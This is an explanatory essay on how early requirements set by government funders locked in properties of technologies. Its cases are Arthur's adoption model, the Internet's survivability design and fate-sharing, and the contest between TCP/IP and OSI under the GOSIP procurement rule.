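# How early mission requirements of publicly funded technologies locked in lasting properties

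## What lock-in means and how a funder's requirement could cause it

Governments have paid for the early development of many technologies that civilians later adopted, including computer networks, nuclear reactors and DNA sequencing. A government that pays for a technology usually has a task of its own in mind. An army may want a network with survivability, the ability to keep working when parts fail or an enemy destroys them. An agency that owns computers from several manufacturers may want interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to work together. A mission requirement is a property that a public funder or buyer demands because its own task needs it. Some of these properties disappear with the project, but others remain decades later in equipment whose owners have never heard of the original task. It is then an open question whether the property lasted because of the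 requirement or would have prevailed without it.

Some requirements concern what outsiders can establish about a technology rather than what it does. Assurance is evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it, and verifiability is how far someone other than the maker can check those claims. A buyer who reads a manufacturer's brake tests has some assurance, and if she can rerun the tests herself, the claim is also verifiable. Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Tests of a lift controller can show that the doors stayed shut between floors in every trial. A proof covers every situation within the specification, but it does not protect against hazards that the specification leaves out. Governments that now fund AI have to decide whether to require assurance,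 verifiability or formal verification, and a requirement that outlasts the funding would be much more valuable than one that ends with it.

### Why an early choice can last

The rails stand 4 feet 8.5 inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. Douglas Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he gained his early experience, and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. That line opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the worldwide history of gauge would have gone differently, perhaps very differently, if they had won.

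This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depended on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. It is also lock-in, meaning that an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if an alternative might be better. The choice has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. New lines also benefit from matching their neighbours, because trains can then run from one to the other.

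That gain from matching is an example of increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Increasing returns can come from users, as with the railways, or from manufacturers, as they learn from experience to build a product better or more cheaply. Not every technology has them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the good dam sites first.

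### Four ways a funder acts on a technology

A public funder can set grant conditions, which are duties that a researcher or firm accepts in return for money or computing time. These might include publishing data by a certain date or building a prototype to a given standard. Grant conditions often take effect before there is a product to sell, when the design is still easy to change, but they bind only the recipients.

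A procurement rule, which limits what a public body may buy, also affects firms that never applied for a grant but want to sell to the government. The size of this effect depends on the government's share of the market and on whether officials follow the rule even when a cheaper product doesn't meet it.

A large early purchase can cause lock-in even without a rule. The manufacturer learns by filling the order, and later buyers may want their units to match those already in service. Light water reactors, which the US Navy developed for submarines, are the standard case of lock-in through public funding.

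When a funder runs a system itself, such as a network or a database, it can decide what everyone who connects must use. By the time it hands the system over, users may have built equipment and habits around that decision.

### Arthur's model of adoption

How much can a single early buyer matter? The usual starting point is a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an order that nobody can predict, and half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each must buy on arrival, takes whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keeps it. Nobody owns or promotes either technology. A buyer's payoff is a personal base value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. With base values of 10 and 8 and a bonus of 0.5,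 the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning buyer | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| B-leaning buyer | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. Suppose A happens to pull ahead. A B-leaning buyer who takes A gives up 2 points of base value and gains half a point for every unit of A's lead. At a lead of 4 she is indifferent and, by assumption, still buys B. At a lead of 5 she does better with A, and so does every later buyer, because each purchase of A lengthens the lead. The same happens in reverse if B pulls ahead.

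Without intervention, the lead moves at random, like the running score in a coin-tossing game, until one technology is five purchases ahead. With these numbers, that takes 25 purchases on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. Someone who knew every payoff in the table but not the order in which buyers arrived could not predict the winner.

If a government orders five units of A before anyone else buys, A starts with a lead of five, which settles the market before the first private buyer arrives. An order of three would not settle it, but would raise A's chances of winning from 50 to 80 percent.

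The result depends heavily on the size of the bonus. Lock-in begins once the lead exceeds the gap in base values divided by the bonus, which here is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4. With a bonus of 0.1, the figure in the version that Puffert reproduces, the lead has to exceed 20, and the same order of five gives A only about a 62 percent chance of winning. With no bonus, the order has no effect on what later buyers choose. So a funder's early order has a large effect only where increasing returns are strong relative to the differences in what buyers want. Returns can also level off, and then both technologies may survive.

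Timing matters as much. If B already leads by 30, a subsidy would have to exceed 13 points to win over even an A-leaning buyer, whereas at the outset anything above 2 points would have won over a B-leaning one. A government order of 26 units of A would barely reopen the contest, and an order of 35 would give A the whole market. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) concludes from an early version of the model that small subsidies for the excluded technology achieve nothing, large ones drive out the dominant technology, and a government with a clear favourite does best to intervene on its behalf at the start.

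The same paper describes what Arthur took to be the most common real case, which resembles that of a mission requirement. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions. By the time those conditions change, users and surrounding equipment have adapted to it. In the example, suppose the first five buyers are public agencies whose task calls for A, and every later buyer is a civilian who leans towards B. The first civilian gets 10.5 from A and 10 from B, and so takes A, as do all the others.

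Whether the government has harmed the civilians depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the requirement. If the government had bought nothing, the civilians would all have taken B, and each would have been half a point worse off because nobody would have given them a head start. If the government had bought five units of B instead, each would have been 2 points better off. The same lock-in therefore looks like a benefit when compared with the first alternative and a harm when compared with the second.

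In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) finds that the founders in the well-known cases, including light water reactors, acted quite deliberately but gave no thought to the larger system that others would build around their choice. He therefore objects to the phrase "historical accidents", which writers on the subject often use. His advice to governments differs from Arthur's. Because early commitments are so hard to undo, he wants public policy to keep options open for longer than impatient market participants would like, and to use the time to learn more. The two recommendations can be reconciled if the funder knows what it wants and has good reason to want it, but a funder that has to guess runs the risk David describes.

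### How often does lock-in do harm?

In Arthur's basic example, neither technology is the wrong one for the market to adopt, since each suits half the buyers. He also built a variant in which everyone has the same payoffs, yet the market settles on the technology that pays less in the long run. Technology A pays 10 to its first adopter and 19 to one who comes after ninety others, while B pays 4 and 31. Each newcomer considers only the current payoff and chooses A, so nobody reaches the higher returns from B.

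The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens much outside theory. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they ask who would know the numbers. If buyers know them and expect many others to follow, they can all choose B. If only one entrepreneur knows them, she can acquire B, sell it below cost to the early adopters and recover the money later. If nobody knows them, choosing A was a reasonable decision that turned out badly, which is common and doesn't show that markets fail. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore separate harmless persistence, and regret that no one could have foreseen, from error that people could have avoided with what they knew. They accept that harmless and unforeseeable path dependence is everywhere, but they cannot find proven cases of avoidable error.

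Their best-known target is the QWERTY keyboard, which David had presented as inferior to the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence for that. The dramatic figures for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and the ergonomic studies they cite put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert quotes a later estimate of about 10 percent, by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, defended QWERTY as a near-optimal design for its original machine, on which neighbouring typebars jammed if a typist struck them in succession. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars follow one another 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This difference rules out the idea that the layout was an accident, but it does less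 to explain why people still use QWERTY on machines with no typebars. Galbraith and Kay look for reasons other than path dependence.

Defenders of path dependence have several replies. Puffert's main point is that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so there is often no entrepreneur who knows the payoffs. Early railway builders, for example, were mostly thinking of local traffic. David objects to the standard of proof. If only errors worth correcting at any price count as serious, the cost of correcting them is ignored, even though a better choice earlier might have avoided it.

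At least one case also looks like costly lock-in. British railways kept using small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert relies on the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut their operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced most of the wagons, and regulation obliged them either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate the collieries and others who owned them. The railways got rid of the wagons only after the state nationalised both the railways and coal mining. The case is still open to dispute, because nobody has worked out whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing the rules sooner.

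So the sceptics have a good case against inferring from a technology's survival that its adoption was a mistake, but they do not try to show that early choices fail to persist. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) also confines its negative finding to private markets and says that less is known about other settings. This limit matters for public funding because a navy choosing an engine does not expect to profit from later civilian sales, so it has little reason to weigh what civilians will want. A private owner of the better alternative can still pay to win users afterwards, but it starts at a disadvantage.

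### A test for crediting the funder

A funder's requirement can lock in good properties as well as bad ones, so showing that it caused a property doesn't show whether the property was good. A lasting property can be attributed to the requirement only if three conditions hold. First, the requirement must have come before the property spread, since otherwise the funder may only have joined a trend. Second, a workable alternative must have existed at the time, or any developer would have chosen the same property. Third, the property must have outlasted the funder's control. If engineers dropped it as soon as the agency stopped paying or giving orders, they had been complying with the requirement and the property was not locked in.

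Stephenson's railway gauge would meet the test for lock-in, with Stephenson taking the funder's role. He chose it before railways spread, a rival team had a broader gauge ready for the same line, and railway companies kept using his gauge long after he could influence their choice.

Meeting all three conditions does not prove that the requirement caused the lock-in. Another buyer might have made the same demand a year later, or the property might have won on its merits. The case is stronger if there is also a visible mechanism, such as a factory that had learned to build only one design or a network that newcomers had to match, because a requirement without increasing returns is unlikely to have a lasting effect, as with the order of five units in a market with no bonus. Failure on any of the conditions is easier to interpret. If the property was already common when the funder asked for it,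 the requirement did not start its spread, however long the property lasted.

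## The early Internet: survivability ranked first, accountability last

Survivability is the property people most often trace to the Internet's military origins. In the popular account, the Pentagon wanted a network that could carry orders after a nuclear attack, and the Internet was the result. TIME's *First Nation in Cyberspace* gave this account when the network had about twenty million users.

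The story of the early Internet merges three projects. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied survivable communications in the early 1960s. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began installing the ARPANET, a computer network, in 1969. From about 1973, the same agency developed the Internet protocols, the shared rules by which separate networks exchange data. In *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*, Noel Chiappa (2009) remarked that people struggle to remember that these were different systems with different goals. The RAND study had the strictest survivability requirement, but nobody built the network it described.

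### Baran's study

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked on communications that could survive an attack, with research funding from the US Air Force. In *Oral-History:Paul Baran* (2024), he describes unreliable communications as the weakest spot in a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Without that capability, each side had a reason to strike first. Nobody then knew how to build a communication system that would survive even collateral damage.

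Baran proposed a network with no central node, in which each node connected to its neighbours. Computers would split each message into blocks, send the blocks along whatever paths were open and reassemble them on arrival. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), he described the technical details in eleven volumes and left most of the material unclassified. He did not mind if the Soviets copied the idea, because he thought the nuclear balance would be steadier if they felt safer too.

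RAND formally proposed the system in 1965. The Air Force backed it, but AT&T, which ran the long-distance telephone lines, thought it could not work. The job would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency, and accounts differ on what happened next. In Baran's account, he and some Pentagon officials doubted that the agency was competent, and he preferred no project to a botched one that would discredit the idea. In *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, a mailing-list discussion among network pioneers, Vint Cerf (2019) recalls that the agency itself turned the plan down as unimplementable or uninteresting.

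### Why ARPA paid for the ARPANET

Baran told Wired that the nuclear origin of the ARPANET is a myth. He says that Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, had terminals connected to different computers and wanted one terminal that could reach them all. Taylor also thought ARPA's researchers would work more efficiently if they could use one another's machines. Larry Roberts, who managed the project, described its purpose as resource sharing too.

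Charles Herzfeld, the ARPA director who gave Taylor his first million dollars, told DARPA (2007) that the agency backed the network because it expected it to help military command and control in the long run and also wanted to help scientists do better science. He denied that ARPA had started it as a command system to survive nuclear attack. The military needed such a system, he said, but building one was not ARPA's job.

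Stephen Lukasik, who became ARPA's director in 1971, gives the military purpose more weight. He has argued that ARPA built the network to meet the needs of command and control under nuclear threat, including survivable control of nuclear forces. Yet in an interview with DARPA (2007), he listed its rationales as connecting computers and sharing machines, databases and software. Steve Crocker (2019), writing in the same discussion as Cerf, offers a way to reconcile these accounts, based on talking to Lukasik. Crocker writes that Lukasik had in mind that the technology could lead to networks able to survive a nuclear war, and found this argument helpful when defending the budget. Lukasik had reason to want such arguments because Congress had begun to demand that defence research have clear military relevance, and he had prepared ARPA's statements on the subject.

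So the disagreement is partly about whose reasons count. Taylor and Roberts can explain why the network was started and designed as it was, and Lukasik can explain why a director kept funding it. But if survivability had been a requirement on the designers, it should have shown in the hardware, and most of the evidence suggests it didn't. Alex McKenzie, who ran the ARPANET's control centre, said in the discussion with Cerf that nobody tried to influence where the telephone company routed the leased lines. The loss of a few major cities would have cut most of them. The first node computers came in rugged cabinets, but McKenzie says these were meant to protect them from careless staff and curious graduate students. In Hawaii, where the machine had no such cabinet, a student crashed it every day by connecting his own project to its power supply.

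Crocker adds that the ARPANET could cope with a few broken links or nodes at normal traffic levels. It was not designed to handle a nuclear war, which would have destroyed much of the equipment while urgent traffic surged. Roberts told him in 2017 that survivability would have required connecting each node to four others instead of two or three, but ARPA did not buy the extra links.

### Survivability returns with the Internet

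By the early 1970s ARPA was also experimenting with packet radio, a wireless version of the ARPANET for vehicles and troops in the field. Robert Kahn, who ran that work, wanted to connect the radio network, a satellite network and the ARPANET. In 1974 he and Cerf published a protocol for doing so.

This time the military need did affect the work. Cerf says the project focused on command and control, which put survivability "back on the table". He and Kahn expected different countries or alliances to run the connected networks, so no single operator could guarantee that all of them would stay up. Cerf commissioned a test in which Strategic Air Command aircraft carried packet radios. The team broke the ARPANET into fragments and rejoined them through radio links between the ground and the air.

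Cerf worried most about a network that split in two. A router elsewhere would know that a computer belonged to that network but not which half it was in, and might send data for that computer to the wrong half. Cerf recalls, though he calls the memory hazy, that the engineer Radia Perlman solved this by treating each fragment as a new network. The demonstration showed that the protocols could recover from a serious break, but Crocker believes the outages in such projects were far smaller than those a large nuclear war would have caused. Cerf also cautions in Nebraska Studies' *Will the Internet Survive* that the Internet is not immune to nuclear attack, since data cannot arrive if no path remains.

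### Clark's seven goals

David Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, set out what he and the other designers had been trying to achieve. The overriding goal was to connect networks that already existed, initially the ARPANET and the packet radio network. Below it came seven others, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or the routers between them fail.
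2. The Internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark wrote that ranking the goals in a different order would have produced "an entirely different network architecture". Survivability came first because the network had to work in a military setting. Accountability, which for him mainly meant tracking who used how much, came last because an army at war cares more about getting resources into use than about billing for them. He thought a commercial designer would have moved each of these two goals to the opposite end of the list.

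Even survivability ranked below the overriding goal of connecting existing networks. ARPA could have designed a single new network spanning wires, radio and satellites, and Clark thought that it might have been more survivable, partly because it could have detected failures faster. But users would have had to abandon the networks they already had. A reply in *Survivability* (2003), another mailing-list exchange, defends the choice on military grounds, arguing that a very robust network that connects to nothing is of little use, and that forces that can reach each other by many networks are more survivable as a whole.

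### What happens when a router fails

The most important consequence of the ranking is where a network keeps its record of a conversation. Suppose computer A is sending computer B a file of 1,000 packets, and a router on the path fails just after A sends packet 600. Packets 596 to 600 are inside the router and are lost.

In one design, the network stores the connection's state. Its routers record which packets they have accepted and which they still have to deliver, so A doesn't need to keep a packet after handing it over. If the router fails, that record is lost. A spare router may offer another path, but it has no record of the connection, so A and B have to open a new connection and either find out how much of the file arrived or start again from packet 1. The network could keep a second copy of the record on the spare router, but it would have to update the copy constantly, and a second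 failure could destroy that too.

The Internet's designers put the record in A and B instead. A remembers which packets B has not yet confirmed, and B remembers which packet it expects next. Say that B has received everything up to packet 595, but its confirmations have reached A only up to 590. The neighbouring routers notice the failure and switch to the spare. A hears nothing more, waits a moment and starts resending from 591. B ignores anything it already has, collects 596 to 600, and the transfer carries on with 601. A has repeated at most ten packets. It could recover in the same way from any number of router failures, as long as a path remained. (The real protocol numbers bytes rather than packets, but the logic is the same.)

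Clark calls this fate-sharing. When a sender crashes, its record of the conversation can safely be lost with it, because the sender can no longer use it. The routers can then be stateless, meaning they keep no essential information about the connections passing through them. They forward datagrams, self-contained packets that each carry their full destination address, so the spare router in the example can handle packet 601 without having seen the previous 600.

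The second goal, supporting several types of service, pushed the design in the same direction. The original protocol, TCP, guaranteed that data arrived complete and in order. This suited file transfers, but on a voice call a missing packet would hold up all the speech behind it until the sender replaced it. A listener would rather hear a fraction of a second of silence. The designers therefore split the protocol. The Internet Protocol (IP) provides only best-effort delivery of datagrams. TCP runs on top of it, in the communicating computers, and adds reliability for applications that need it. Voice and other applications that can't tolerate the delay can use a simpler protocol, UDP.

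### How much credit the requirement deserves

The ARPANET fails the test for crediting a funder because its designers were not required to make it survive anything beyond ordinary breakdowns. The case for crediting the funder is much stronger for the Internet protocols. Survivability was a goal before the protocols spread, and there was a workable alternative, X.25, a standard that telephone companies used for data networks in which the network itself was supposed to guarantee delivery. The resulting design also outlasted the funder's control. ARPA's successor shut down the ARPANET in 1990, yet routers across the commercial Internet still forward datagrams without tracking the conversations they belong to. The design became locked in because each new network gained by using the protocol that the others already used, although TCP/IP first had to displace several rivals.

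Similar designs arose elsewhere without a survivability requirement, which somewhat weakens the case that this requirement shaped the Internet. The French research network CYCLADES did not have to survive a war, yet in the early 1970s it used datagrams and left reliability to the computers at the edge of the network. In Britain, Donald Davies arrived at packet switching while thinking about how people could share computers efficiently. ARPA's designers also had other reasons to choose datagrams, which require very little of the networks that carry them and so help in connecting existing networks that differ from one another.

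Clark also drew up his ranking about fifteen years after the first proposal. He notes that the proposal did not particularly emphasize datagrams or separate TCP from IP, and that both features emerged through repeated building and testing. His list may therefore make the process look more orderly than it was. Still, Cerf's aircraft experiment and Chiappa's recollection that people often talked about military command in project meetings around 1979 suggest that the concern was real at the time. The military requirement probably gave the designers a strong reason to keep connection records out of the network, though a civilian project might have reached a similar design without it.

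A shortage of addresses has since eroded part of this survivability. In the mid-1970s, engineers proposed variable-length addresses, which could have grown with the network. According to Clark, the group rejected them because routers of the day would have struggled to read them at full line speed, then about 1.5 megabits per second. The fixed-length addresses it chose allow only about 4.3 billion combinations. As these ran short, operators began to let many devices share one address behind a box that records which device opened which connection. If the box restarts, it can lose these records and break every connection through it, which is the kind of failure that fate-sharing was supposed to prevent.

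### What the low-ranked goals cost

Some of the design's inefficiencies turned out to be minor. Every packet carries about 40 bytes of addressing and control information. A single typed character therefore travelled as 41 bytes, but for a packet with 1,000 bytes of data the overhead is only 4 percent. Because the endpoints resend lost packets, a replacement may also cross several networks a second time. Clark considered this tolerable when one packet in a hundred went missing, but not when one in ten did. In comments he added to the paper in 2013, he observed that people had accepted both inefficiencies.

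Misbehaving computers were a harder problem. A network that keeps no record of conversations depends on the machines at its ends to follow the rules, and it has few ways to restrain one that does not. When a link is congested, for example, relief depends largely on each sender slowing itself down. Routers also choose a path from a packet's destination, so a computer can often put a false return address on what it sends unless its network operator checks. Attackers use this to flood a victim with traffic while hiding where it came from.

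Accounting suffered for the same reason. A telephone company can bill for a call because its equipment records when the call begins and ends, whereas a stateless router handles each packet separately. Cerf and Kahn had described accounting as an important function in their first paper, but fifteen years later the Internet had few tools for it. The ranking may not be the whole explanation. Clark says that in 1988 the designers "just did not know how to think about this", and people may rank a problem low because they lack a solution.

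The mechanisms that repaired failures also hid programming errors. They repaired the errors' effects, so faulty software kept working and the only symptom was that it ran slowly. This left operators with little evidence of how well the network's parts were working. Clark regrets that nothing required the system to report when it was correcting errors, though he adds that the architecture had no obvious place to send such reports.

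### Adding security afterwards

The word "security" does not appear in the 1988 list. Looking back in 2013, Clark found this odd and noted that he had discussed survivability without even hinting that an attacker might cause the failures. Around 2008, he put security first in his list for a future Internet.

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. The routing protocol has no built-in way to check these announcements, an omission that came to affect widely used systems. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad, other networks accepted it, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

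The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. These records covered half of the announced routes for IPv4, the older address format, by May 2024, and more than half in 2025. They protect a route only where other networks check them. The check also covers only the final network listed in a route, so an attacker can still announce a false path that ends at the right network.

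The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, had a similar weakness, because a computer could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. Engineers published the first version in 1997, but in 2025 only about a third of Internet users relied on DNS servers that check the signatures, and owners had signed around one in twenty .com names.

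Arthur's model of adoption helps to explain the slow start. Signing has little value until others check the signatures, and vice versa, so the first adopters do the work for almost no benefit. RPKI probably overcame this problem sooner because a modest number of large carriers handle much of the world's traffic. Once they began to reject false routes, publishing a record protected its owner almost immediately. With DNSSEC, a mistake in the signatures can make a website unreachable for everyone who checks them, which gives owners a reason not to use it.

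Web encryption spread much further, to the great majority of pages people load. A browser and a website can encrypt their traffic without help from the networks in between, so the same design that made routing hard to secure made encryption easy to add. Encryption also made DNSSEC somewhat less urgent, because a browser will usually warn users if a forged DNS answer sends them to the wrong site.

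### Survivable protocols and fragile services

Clark distinguished the architecture from the networks built with it. The protocols can use a spare path after a failure, but only if someone has paid for one. To save money, some operators in the 1980s left single points whose failure could cut their network in two.

The large cloud outages of 2025 exposed a similar problem in the services that run over the network. On 20 October, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, fell out of sync and left an empty DNS entry for a database service in Northern Virginia. The database servers were intact and network paths to them existed, but software that looked up the address got no answer. Many other Amazon services relied on that database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks were among those affected.

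Cloudflare relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November, a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file that the company sends to its servers worldwide. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handles web traffic, and the software crashed. Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June, when a policy entry with blank fields spread across its regions within seconds and crashed the system that checks incoming requests.

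None of these companies lost service because routers failed to route around damage. In that sense the design met its original requirement well, and most of the Internet kept carrying traffic throughout. But fate-sharing protects a conversation only while the computers at both ends still work. When thousands of businesses rent the computers at their end from the same provider, one faulty update can stop them all, even if there are spare paths between networks.

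Baran's remedy was to avoid any central node. A business can apply it by running its service with two independent providers, but it then has to pay for both and keep them synchronized every day, and it benefits only during an outage. Many businesses decide against it, much as ARPA decided against a fourth link for each ARPANET node.

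## TCP/IP and OSI: two government mandates for interoperable networks

During the 1980s the US government backed two incompatible ways of connecting computers from different manufacturers. The Defense Department required TCP/IP, the Internet protocols, on its research network from 1983. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to start buying products that followed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols from an international committee. Since both had government backing, that alone can't explain why TCP/IP now runs on almost every computer network while OSI appears mainly in textbooks.

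### How TCP/IP reached the universities

In 1975 Vint Cerf and colleagues from several countries proposed a datagram protocol to the CCITT, the body that set international telecommunication standards. The telephone engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. The historian Andrew Russell recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) that Cerf was so discouraged that he gave up chairing the international group and went to work for ARPA. There he and Robert Kahn could develop TCP/IP within a small community of the agency's contractors.

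The Defense Department published the TCP/IP protocols as standards in 1980, but computers on the ARPANET still used an older protocol. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting it, and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. This requirement was unusually easy to enforce because ARPA controlled the network.

ARPA had also paid to make the change cheaper. Many computer scientists used Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer industry, so it licensed Unix to universities for a nominal fee. Researchers at Berkeley distributed an improved version, and ARPA paid to have TCP/IP included in it, which *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996) dates to 1981. Sun Microsystems, which made Unix workstations, also put TCP/IP into its own operating system. A department that bought a Unix machine for some other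 purpose therefore got TCP/IP with it.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) spread the protocols well beyond defence contractors. From 1985, a university that accepted NSF money for an Internet connection had to run TCP/IP on its network and give access to all qualified users. The NSF also built NSFNET, a national backbone linking regional networks, and spent about $200 million on expanding it between 1986 and 1995. The backbone became roughly 800 times faster between 1985 and 1991, and networks in sixteen other countries had joined by the end of 1989. The economists Mowery and Simcoe, in *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, think TCP/IP owes much of its eventual dominance to the NSF's choice, because the many users it created made the protocol more attractive to later users. They add that the NSF chose TCP/IP partly because Berkeley Unix already included it.

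### The official successor

Many of the engineers Cerf left behind joined the OSI project. It began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to set standards for networks. They wanted interoperability, partly so that smaller firms could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. ISO's new committee divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, which let separate groups work on each layer.

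Any interested party could take part, and hundreds of engineers did. Each standard had to pass through four stages of drafting and approval. Russell reports complaints over whether a text should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". IBM, which had its own network system to sell, skilfully steered the meetings to suit its business. The most serious dispute was between computer scientists, who wanted datagrams, and telephone engineers, who insisted on virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection and keeps track of it. Neither side gave way, so the committee included both, which meant that two products could follow OSI and still be unable to exchange data.

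Even so, OSI seemed likely to become the standard. IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell invested heavily in it, as did governments in Europe, North America and Asia. General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible machines, was a leading supporter. The Internet was still a research network closed to commercial traffic, and Russell thinks OSI was "the only game in town" for businesses that wanted to connect different kinds of computers. In 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the Defense Department move to OSI. The department agreed, although it had funded the development of TCP/IP.

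### A rule about purchases

In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, brought together 19 government organisations to write the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. A profile lists which of a standard's options a product must have. GOSIP was meant to give agencies requirements they could copy into a purchase order.

The government published GOSIP as a federal standard in August 1988, and it became a procurement rule on 15 August 1990. *GOSIP Overview* describes it as compulsory for all purchases of new networking products and services and for major upgrades. The government hoped that requiring agencies to buy OSI products would lead manufacturers to make more of them. The text that NIST issued for the second version lists stimulating the development of commercial OSI products among GOSIP's aims.

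Manufacturers were far behind in supporting OSI. In 1987 the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit organisation that promoted and tested OSI, chose TCP/IP for its own internal network because Sun's computers didn't yet support OSI. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* quotes one of its researchers conceding that this might "look bad". In July of that year Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence, described the OSI protocols as experimental, but he planned to make them the department's only mandatory protocols two years after GOSIP became a federal standard. When the purchasing rule took effect, OSI still had no finished way to route data between separately run networks, look up names or manage a network.

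The profile narrowed the options but left large gaps. Its first version covered only electronic mail and file transfer, with no OSI replacement for Telnet, the TCP/IP program that government staff used to log in to distant computers. The rule applied only to products that did the same jobs as the profile's protocols. The Bureau's testing was also incomplete. It covered only the lower four of the seven layers and left the upper three, which include mail and file transfer, to the Corporation for Open Systems. The Corporation soon drew criticism for rejecting test tools that Europeans had already built.

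### Buying OSI and running TCP/IP

Agencies could also comply with the rule without using OSI. In *GOSIP & compliance*, a mailing-list discussion, Purvy (2022) quotes a history of the period in which network administrators resisted the policy and kept their TCP/IP networks, noting that the mandate covered only procurement.

Suppose an agency ordered 200 Unix workstations in 1991. To comply with the rule, it specified OSI software for mail and file transfer, and the supplier included it. The workstations also came with TCP/IP, which the agency's older machines already used. Staff who switched on TCP/IP could immediately reach all of those machines, while staff who installed the OSI software could reach only the few colleagues who had also installed it. The agency would still have complied if it never installed the OSI software. Many agencies apparently did something like this. In 1994 Tech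 Monitor reported observers' view that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule "was simply left in its wrapping", though nobody seems to have counted how much.

In Arthur's model of adoption, every purchase makes a technology more attractive to the next buyer. That works for a network protocol only if the buyer switches it on. An unopened package gave its manufacturer some revenue, which might have paid for better products later, but it gave the next agency nobody to connect to. The earlier requirements for TCP/IP did not have this weakness:

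| Requirement | Who had to comply | What they had to do | What happened if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET switchover, 1983 | Sites on the ARPANET | Run TCP/IP | They lost their connection |
| NSF grant condition, from 1985 | Universities that took NSF money for an Internet connection | Run TCP/IP | They could not have the money |
| GOSIP, from August 1990 | Federal agencies buying network products | Specify OSI products | The purchase broke the rule, but the network worked as before |

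A requirement to use OSI might still have failed. In 1983 ARPA could demand TCP/IP because working software existed, at least for the common machines, and the sites were few and depended on the agency. In 1990 an order to run only OSI would have cut agencies off from services they relied on, and they would probably have asked for exemptions. The Bureau had tried to ease the change with a gateway that translated between the two protocol families. Jerry Mulvenna, who ran its OSI test network, hoped this would push TCP/IP users "gently, in the direction of OSI". But the gateway also made it easier to stay with TCP/IP, because users could communicate with OSI systems without switching.

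### How the government gave up

By 1993 officials could see that agencies' use of TCP/IP was still growing, and NIST appointed a panel of nine federal staff to work out what to do. Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) likened GOSIP's official status to that of "the official toothpaste for the Olympic games". Bradner, who was active in the Internet's own standards body, was pleased that the panel's draft put that body's standards on an equal footing with ISO's. Until then, officials could treat TCP/IP as a research project without a proper pedigree.

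The panel received 81 comments. According to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, by panel member Milo Medin, American organisations favoured the draft by two to one and foreign organisations opposed it by three to one. Most standards organisations strongly disliked it. Only a few federal agencies commented, although the rule applied to them. In its final report in May 1994, the panel concluded that no single protocol family met all of the government's needs and that agencies should choose protocols on technical and market grounds.

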